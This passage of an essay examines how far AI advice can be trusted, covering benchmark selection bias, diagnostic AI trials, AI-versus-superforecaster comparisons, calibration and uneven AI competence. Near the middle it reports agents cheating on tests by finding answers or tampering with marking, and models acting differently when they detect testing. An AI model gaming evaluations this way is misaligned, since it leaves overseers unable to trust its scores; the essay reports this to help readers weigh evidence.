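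If testers know how their cases differ from the real ones, they can correct for the difference. Li and colleagues do this by giving more weight to the kinds of task that are rarer in testing than in use. This works only if testers know how common each kind is in both settings, and it can't correct for kinds of case the test never included. When weighting won't work, researchers have to test the system again on new people. ADNEX's developers used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and researchers later checked the model on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

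### Picking the winner afterwards

Suppose 20 systems are each right 75% of the time, no better than the nurse, and their errors are independent. If a magazine tests them on 250 questions, the top score will average about 80%, and on 40 questions it will average about 87%. A reader who sees only that score will think the winner is clearly better than the nurse. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that the score of a single model chosen in advance is unbiased, but the highest of many noisy scores is, on average, higher than the winner would get on new data.

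The effect is smaller in large public tests, partly because models succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on 500 programming tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, which was probably about 0.9 points too high, and the test could not clearly separate the top 13 models. In 2025 the record on this test rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were under 0.9 points. Across 14 tests, the top score was overstated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. An error of that size could easily lead someone to pick the wrong system, but it wouldn't create a ten-point lead over a person.

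Hidden selection is harder to allow for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, let a few favoured developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. In its simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger rival this way. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) derives a stricter threshold for claiming that one model is better than another, which holds however the developer chose the version it submitted. But the threshold depends on the number of versions, which outsiders seldom know.

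Users also report results selectively, without meaning to. If a thousand people each ask ten yes-or-no questions of a system that only guesses, about one of them will get ten right answers, and that person is the most likely to recommend the system to friends. Selective reporting distorts evidence about rare failures even more, because leaving out one failure in 3,000 cases makes a record that falls short seem to pass.

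The simplest remedy is to choose a system on one set of cases and judge it on another. The nurse can use 20 questions to pick one of several chatbots, then trust only its score on the next 20. Even if it answered all of those correctly, its true error rate could still be about 15%, by the rule of three.

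## Scored tests and forecasts: comparing AI with people where the answer is known

Researchers have given people and AI systems the same problems in fields such as medical diagnosis and forecasting, but nobody has given both the nurse and an AI system 250 questions about moving abroad. Most of the existing comparisons measure standalone accuracy, which is how often the AI is right when it works alone. People who take the AI's advice can be less accurate than the AI alone.

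### Simulated patients

In October 2026, *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

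*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or AI first read two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina had a fever and low blood oxygen. They could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which had the full case file, answered each request and gave only the information requested. If someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the Gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

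Sequential diagnosis is much closer to a doctor's work than an exam is. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, quotes Dominic King of Microsoft AI on the usual multiple-choice tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The sequential format also exposes a system that gets its answers by ordering every test available. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases but spent an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO has the model play a panel of five doctors, including one who objects to expensive tests. With it, o3 was right in 79.9% of cases and spent $2,397 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians.

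The test relied on two other language models, but their errors were too rare to explain the 47-point gap. One, the Gatekeeper, could have given away answers. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. The other model judged the diagnoses and could have marked them wrongly. The physicians marked 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with it on five, usually because they thought it was too strict.

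The choice of comparison group matters more. The physicians in the 2025 version had a median of 12 years' experience and scored 20%, so Microsoft reported that its system was four times as accurate. Compared with physicians who could use references, it is a little over twice as accurate. This comparison is fairer because a patient's doctor can look things up. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, adds that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and Microsoft tested neither. The study is therefore good evidence that the system diagnoses these cases more accurately than a generalist working alone, but it provides no evidence about whether a patient who can see the right specialist should prefer the system.

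The system may also have read some of the cases in training, since a journal had published them. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended. That precaution was sensible in 2025, but it gets weaker with every new model unless someone adds newer cases. Sizov reports that the best results in the *Science* study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both more recent than the models in the 2025 version. The doctors who searched online might also have found a published case.

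The Gatekeeper had the whole case file and answered in clinical language, whereas a patient at home may forget a symptom, describe it badly or not realise that it is one, and cannot order a scan. For her, the system's 83% accuracy is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. But she is also a much worse diagnostician than any of the physicians, so the system could be much less accurate and still meet Raz's condition.

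Such comparisons have included real patients, but only in small numbers. Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of 76 emergency patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI's o1 had identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. If either the model or the physician, but not both, was right for 30% of the patients, then by Kotawala's formula a test of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more, so the model's 12-point lead over the first physician could easily be luck.

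### Patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system Google built to interview patients by text chat, on patients who had not yet been diagnosed. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before their visit. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it.

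Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had ranked up to seven possible diagnoses, and its accuracy depends on how far down the list one reads:

| Final diagnosis appeared | Share of 98 patients |
|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 56% |
| In the first three | 75% |
| Anywhere on the list | 90% |

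The last figure is relevant to a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider, but a patient who wants to know what she has is better served by the 56%. That rate comes from 98 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%.

Other physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but rated the human plans as more practical and better value. AMIE produced its diagnoses and plans without examining anyone.

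The comparison wasn't independent, however, because the clinic's staff received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. Of the 60 who answered a survey, 16 hadn't got round to reading it, but the others may have taken ideas from it, which would make the two sets of diagnoses more alike. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended largely on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, which may be either because clinicians borrowed from it or because the cases were easier.

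The physicians watching never had to stop a conversation. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The result also applies only to a selected group. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or had only a phone to chat on. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the results combine two systems.

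A system's accuracy also depends on how much information it has when it answers. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. People who ask a chatbot about a new symptom are usually at the earlier stage, when several diagnoses are still possible.

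### Forecasts

Forecasting avoids several of these problems. The organisers fix the question and the date in advance, everyone answers before the event, and the outcome shows who was right. A nurse could follow such a record without any expertise, just as Goldman's onlookers could check the astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. The questions are mostly about politics, economics and other public events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June.

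The answers to forecasting questions can't have leaked into training data, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets, and updates its rankings as the answers come in. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same open questions.

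Researchers who don't want to wait sometimes "backtest" a system on questions whose answers are already known, and tell it to search only for older articles. This is less secure than waiting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with the best forecasters, describes how search engines misdate pages and so let later news through. In one backtest, the AI scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111 on the Brier score, where lower is better. Superforecasters are people identified as exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The researchers who ran the backtest found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and a lead of 0.003 is so small that a few leaked answers could have produced it.

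Even a genuine test can mislead people who read the scores too early. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median in preliminary results in March 2026. By April, as more questions resolved, three had dropped below it. The company has a commercial interest in the superforecasters' reputation, but anyone can check this claim against the rankings.

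### How the best AI forecasters compare with the best people

AI forecasters have improved quickly. GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Longterm Wiki, and a straight-line projection put parity in November 2026. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

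The Metaculus tournaments show a similar change. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of ten AI systems against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
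| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson reported the spring result in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). The summer gap is even smaller. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, because scores vary a great deal from question to question and could hide a modest human lead.

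The result also depends on the choice of bot. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, it scored −12.08, so someone who picked a bot without knowing the rankings would probably have done worse than the professionals. In the individual rankings for the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The ForecastBench figures are harder to interpret because most people quote them on the Brier Index, on which higher is better. A forecaster's index is the probability they would have to give the correct outcome every time to get the same Brier score. Someone who always gives the correct outcome 80% has a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.2², which is 0.04, and an index of 80. Lightning Rod, which makes one of the competing systems, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the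 superforecaster median is still first, with an overall index of 69.3 (a Brier score of about 0.094), and that its own model is fourth, with 67.7 (about 0.104).

The gap looked wider in spring 2026 on questions from prediction markets alone. Good Judgment reports a squared error of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, which is about 50% larger. On the index, the superforecasters did as well as someone who always gave the correct outcome a probability of about 80%, and the AI did as well as someone who always gave it 76%.

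These comparisons put the AI at a disadvantage in one respect. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The bots look stronger in an open competition, where people enter individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup in August and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

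The top AI forecasters are therefore roughly level with the best human teams, and the remaining disagreement is about a few points either way. That disagreement hardly matters to the nurse, because she is not a superforecaster. If she wants to know how likely Australia is to raise its visa fees next year, one of the leading systems would almost certainly give a better estimate than she would. But she may not have access to one, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

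### When the answer is partly on the question sheet

Prediction markets let people bet on events, and the price of a bet reflects how likely the bettors collectively think the event is. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price along with each market question. A system that repeated the price would get a very good score without doing any forecasting.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters had beaten the market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. A system called Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. Dominus corrected for the number of tests, because if all 527 forecasters were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still seem to beat it at the usual 5% threshold.

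A company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), tests whether combining a forecast with the market price gives a better prediction than the price alone. A forecaster can pass this test even if it scores a little worse than the price. Across 25 rounds, the leading models added almost nothing, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added far more, but the preprint had only one round of their forecasts.

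If a market exists for the nurse's question, she can look up the price herself and gains little from asking an AI. But most of her questions have no market. For those, an AI's high score on market questions is poor evidence, because the score may depend on a price that she cannot supply. Scores on questions without a market price are a better guide, as are scores from Metaculus tournaments when no market covers the same event.

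### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

How well calibrated a system is depends both on the subject and on how someone obtains its confidence.

The worst results come from very hard questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues collected expert-level questions in many academic subjects and asked models to state their confidence with each answer. The models of early 2025 got fewer than 15% right, and their confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models had failed. Today's models are also far more capable. But people also tend to ask AI the questions they find hardest.

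Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by counting how often it repeats its answer, but a model can keep repeating a wrong answer, as Ding found with GPT-4.1.

Forecasting systems can do better because their makers can use thousands of settled questions to correct them. One method, Platt scaling, uses past forecasts to find out whether a system's probabilities tend to be too close to 50% or too far from it, and adjusts new forecasts to match. If a system's 20% forecasts have come true only about 11% of the time, and its other forecasts are too close to 50% in the same way, the method would change a new 20% to about 11% and a new 80% to about 89%. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that in one study the AI beat the human crowd only after this correction, which the researchers had not applied to the crowd. That makes the comparison unfair, but the correction is still a legitimate way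 to build a better adviser, as long as it is based on earlier questions. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability gets the uncorrected number.

Models can also express doubt by declining to answer, but most tests give no credit for that. OpenAI (2025), in *Why language models hallucinate*, compared two of its models on short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
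| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Accuracy, the usual score, would rank o4-mini slightly ahead of the other model. But when o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model. Someone who cannot check the answers should clearly prefer the other model.

### From a test score to a user's question

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard one. The 100% is evidence of what the model can do with well-chosen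 support, but neither score measures what a user will get in a chat window, which has neither set-up. Microsoft's 83% was likewise achieved by a model running inside MAI-DxO, not by the same model in an ordinary chatbot.

A system can also earn a score by cheating, for instance by finding the answers or tampering with the marking. The security start-up Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, but Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models were near opposite ends of the range, so a developer's name is a poor guide. These results can't establish how often a model cheats on other tests, but they are a reason not to trust a high score from a model that cheated often unless someone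 has checked how it got its answers. Forecasts about real events are much harder to cheat on, since the answer doesn't exist yet.

Models may also behave differently when they detect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use than it appears.

Finally, the questions that are easiest to score are often not the ones people need answered. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen. Alexander points out that it is still unclear how far AI's success extends to conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one thing is if another happens. The nurse needs two of these, one for how likely she is to be content in two years if she moves to Melbourne and one for how likely if she stays in Manchester, but she will be able to check only the forecast for the choice she makes.

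## Formal models and field experiments: uneven competence and the case at hand

Even a test made up of exactly the questions nurses ask would give only an average. Suppose the system is right on 85% of them and the nurse on 75%. The system might have an 85% chance of being right on each question, in which case she should always follow it. Or it might always be right on 70% of the questions and right half the time on the other 30%, which also averages 85%. She should then follow it on the 70% and trust herself on the rest. If she is right 75% of the time in both groups, that would make her right 92.5% of the time overall, but only if she can tell which group a question belongs to.

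Researchers often call this uneven competence "jaggedness." It makes the generality problem, the question of which success rate applies to an answer, so pressing for AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works out what follows when users know a system's average quality but not where it fails.

### A line of questions with gaps in it

Gans places every question on a line, with similar questions close together. Each has a number as its answer, and the answer wanders at random along the line, so neighbouring questions usually have similar answers but not always. The AI knows the right answer at some points, which are scattered at random. For any other question it draws a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side, which is the best guess it could make. If those known points are at distances a and b, the expected squared error is

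ab ÷ (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. In a gap of length 8, it is about 0.9 at a distance of 1 from either end and 2 in the middle. The average error over a gap is a sixth of its length.

Gans illustrates the trouble with averages with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe and relies on the engineer's figure, she will wrongly judge the bridge safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a large gap, because large gaps take up more room.

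When the known points are scattered at random, the gap that contains her question is on average twice the mean gap. Because the points fall independently of one another, the expected distance from her question to the next point on the right is a full mean gap rather than half of one. The same is true on the left, which makes two mean gaps. More generally, the factor is 1 plus the square of (standard deviation ÷ mean), so it would be 1 if the spacing were perfectly even. The bridge's spans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the factor is 1.36, and 5 × 1.36 is again 6.8.

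In the model, following the AI is worse than doing without it when the error exceeds the user's tolerance, which is lower when the stakes are higher. A user who can't see the error on her own question has to follow the AI always or never, and she should follow it only if the average error is within her tolerance. That average is a third of the mean gap. If she treated every gap as average in length, she would expect only a sixth of the mean gap, and might adopt a system that does her more harm than good.

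A user who could see the AI's error on each question would do better, because she could follow the AI only where the error was tolerable. The table applies Gans's formulas, starting from a system that is worth exactly zero to someone who always follows it. A system that made no errors would be worth 100.

| Known points | Value if she always follows | Value if she follows only where the error is tolerable | Questions with too much error |
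|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 0 | 34 | 39% |
| Twice as many | 50 | 55 | 12% |
| Four times as many | 75 | 75 | 1% |

Knowing where the system is reliable helps most when the system is only just good enough to follow blindly, and very little once it is much better than that. Gans makes the same point about employers who require staff to check an AI's work. The requirement is worthwhile if a check costs less than the harm it prevents.

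Gans also stresses that improvement leaves the unevenness unchanged. If the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, a walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones. The proportions do stay the same, but the last column matters more to a user, and it falls from 39% to 1%. In the model, unevenness would remain a serious problem only if people took on riskier questions as the system improved, which they may well do.

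### Where the model departs from real tests and real users

The inspection paradox arises because the engineer gives every span equal weight, regardless of length. Gans accepts that the paradox disappears if a benchmark samples questions as users do. Chatbot Arena comes closer to this than MMLU because it gets its questions from its users. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, does not weight them by how often people ask about each one.

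The correction can go either way. Suppose a benchmark gives ten subjects equal weight, and a system is right 95% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. Its score is 88%. If half of people's questions concern the two weak subjects, the system will be right 77.5% of the time, but if only one in twenty does, it will be right about 93% of the time. Gans assumes that users' questions fall evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common matters, on which developers have plenty of training data, their questions will tend to fall in the small gaps. The factor of two therefore follows from an assumption about where questions fall and is not a measurement of real systems.

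Even a perfectly representative benchmark would not show the nurse whether the AI system is competent on her particular question. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the paradox.

The model also assumes that doing without the AI works equally well for every question. But Raz's condition compares the system with the nurse, whose competence is uneven too. A gap in the system's knowledge is no reason to override it if she knows even less about the subject, as she may with an obscure visa rule. She needs to be wary where the system is weak and she is strong, so she has to know her own strengths as well as the system's weaknesses.

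### The consultants

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

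About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up a product for a neglected market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The interviews contained details that changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training.

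The researchers chose the brand problem because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but doesn't show that they were common. It also measured people using an AI rather than the AI alone. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might well solve the problem. But both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and a consultant who had just seen GPT-4 do well on the shoes had no obvious reason to expect it to fail on the brands.

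### How uneven newer models are

Gans assumes that improving a model never makes any of its answers worse, and that all its gaps shrink by the same proportion. Measurements from 2026 contradict both assumptions.

*AutoLab* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Three improved modestly, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than its predecessor on a scale from 0 to 1. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall but got worse at programming graphics chips. With so few tasks, some of these changes may be due to chance. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists similar earlier findings, including that some larger models did worse on certain tests and that more reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy.

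Gaps in AI competence also close at very different speeds. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemini models on nine kinds of puzzle modelled on a human intelligence test. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than fiftyfold. One puzzle, given both in words and as a picture, asked which shapes would balance a set of scales. The models came close to mastering the version in words but improved much more slowly on the pictures, although the mathematics was the same. They made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, showed a similar pattern on the visual puzzles. A user could easily run into this difference unknowingly, for example by uploading a photograph of a form instead of typing out its text.

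A rising average score can also hide how often answers are still incomplete. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on 615 business questions. With partial credit, the score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4. When only complete answers counted, it rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. The shortfall from a perfect score fell by nearly two-thirds on the first measure but by only about 40% on the second. The second measure is more relevant to someone who needs every part of an answer to be right, such as the nurse applying for registration.

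The newest models are still uneven. GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark in early November 2026, the best model scored 12%. By the end of that month GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. A buyer who picked the overall winner to write software might therefore have chosen badly. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so a low score doesn't mean that people would do better.

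Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, thinks AI's weak spots have changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) wrote that Claude Fable 5.2's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors in the result. But the first version was joyless, and when he asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model gave confident readings that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but had found none of them itself.

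These are one user's impressions, and Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model or his own instructions. If he is right, though, the remaining failures are harder for a novice to catch. The nurse can't look up whether the system has misjudged what matters to her, the way she can check an exam rule.

### Learning where a system works

Users in Gans's model can learn where the AI is reliable by testing it, because the model assumes that similar questions have similar error. This takes longer the more ways questions can differ. For one moderately rough pattern of errors, halving Gans's upper bound on the remaining uncertainty takes about four times as many tests if questions differ in two respects, and about 16 times as many if they differ in six. Gans calls this result a speed limit on learning, but it is strictly a guaranteed minimum speed for a careful tester, who may learn faster. Still,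 a hospital that always asks for the same kind of summary will plausibly learn a system's weak spots sooner than someone who asks a chatbot about everything.

Gans also describes how people who use a system only where they already trust it never find out that a new version has improved elsewhere. Asking an occasional low-stakes question outside the familiar area is an easy way to avoid this.

The nurse can start by testing the system on questions from her own life and work whose answers she now knows. These resemble her next question more closely than a benchmark does, and their answers are less likely to have been in the training data. But a small random sample can easily miss a kind of question the system gets wrong. If the system always fails on one kind that makes up a tenth of her questions, ten randomly chosen past cases have a 35% chance of including none, and 20 have a 12% chance.

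She can find the boundary faster by choosing cases deliberately. She might take a registration question that the system answers correctly and change one fact at a time, such as where the applicant trained or when they last worked. She would then compare each answer with the regulator's rules. The ideal tester in Gans's model does something similar, always testing where she is least sure.

One attempt per question may not be enough. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had models look for flaws in software requirements, and the newer ones generally varied more from run to run than older ones such as GPT-4o. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models can solve harder tasks, but it counted a task as solvable if the model solved it at least once, and the nurse will usually ask only once.

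**Rephrasing.** She can also reword the same question in separate conversations and look for contradictions. Agreement between the answers tells her less if the system's mistakes tend to persist through rewording. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system is right 85% of the time and that rewording changes 10% of its right answers. If rewording also changes 60% of its wrong answers, an answer that changes was originally wrong about half the time, while one that stays the same is wrong only 7% of the time. But if rewording changes only 20% of the wrong answers, an answer that stays the same is still wrong 14% of the time, barely below the original 15%.

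Ding found that GPT-4.1 often kept giving the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly, which suggests that mistakes can be very stable. However, Ding did not reword the questions, and rewording might expose mistakes that depend on a particular phrase.

**Abstention.** Finally, she can ask the system to say so when it doesn't know. In OpenAI's comparison of two small models, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right was only two percentage points below that of o4-mini, which answered nearly all of them. Assuming the two models knew about equally much, GPT-5-thinking-mini would have got only about two of every 52 declined questions right if it had tried. Its refusals were therefore an excellent sign that it would have been wrong, but when it did answer, it was still often wrong.

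Those two models differed in how readily they declined without being asked to, so asking a system to abstain may achieve less. Abstention also can't protect the nurse if she doesn't mention that she did part of her training in Ireland, because the system then has no reason to decline.

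## Study design: checking advice whose results come late, vary by luck or cannot be compared

The nurse can look up whether she needs the exam, but not whether she should take the job. She can only wait to see how her decision turns out, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some advice may take too long to check. Suppose a 30-year-old asks a chatbot which pension fund to join. He will learn how good the choice was when he retires in his late sixties. The developer will have withdrawn the model decades before then, so even a clear result won't help anyone decide whether to use it.

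Even when results come sooner, luck makes it hard to tell whether the advice was good. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgery helps 60% of people with a certain back problem and physiotherapy helps 50%. An adviser who recommends surgery is right, but 40% of the patients who follow the advice will be no better. If a patient initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser picked the better treatment, a successful operation should raise that to only about 55% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50)). Telling the two treatments apart reliably would take nearly 400 patients on each.

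Even if the result came quickly and didn't depend on luck, the nurse would have nothing to compare it with. If she moves to Melbourne and is lonely, she can't tell whether she would have been lonelier in Manchester. Raz's test compares following the system with following her own judgement, but when the two disagree, she can see the result of only one.

### Records with cases missing

Institutions that handle thousands of cases can average out luck, but their own decisions determine which results they see. This is the selective labels problem, which researchers have studied mostly in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court. A relocation service that followed up only the nurses who moved would never learn how the nurses it told to stay would have fared in Australia.

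*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers refused a loan that the AI would have made.

Lenders that replace loan officers with an algorithm can't see how many of the people it turns down would have repaid, though they can see that decisions are faster and cheaper. This casts some doubt on a popular example of successful automation, which the psychologists Kahneman and Klein call an unequivocal improvement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

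Retraining a model on such records can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, equivalent to a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants have one characteristic and the rest have another. The lender's first model happens to favour the smaller group, so the lender accepts only that group, and all of them repay. The model is so simple that raising its estimate for one group lowers its estimate for the other, so retraining pushes it as far as possible towards predicting that the larger group will default. A more flexible model could avoid this mistake, but it would still have no evidence about the people the lender refused.

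### Advice that brings about what it predicts

Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. His predictions were usually right because he examined the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a hospital could repeat this with a statistical model. In their example, the hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of the side effects, and reserves it for those whom the model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented figures, survival might change like this:

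| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 20% |

Under the new policy, an extra fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the model now ranks patients more accurately. If the two tumour groups are the same size, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died (counting ties as half) rises from 60% to 71%.

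A calibration check would expose the harm here, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But good advice can worsen calibration too. If a model warns people that they are at high risk of a heart attack and they take drugs that prevent one, its warnings will look exaggerated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it has changed nobody's outcome and was therefore useless for the decision. A record of predictions is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also knows what people did in response.

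### Which kinds of advice can build up a record

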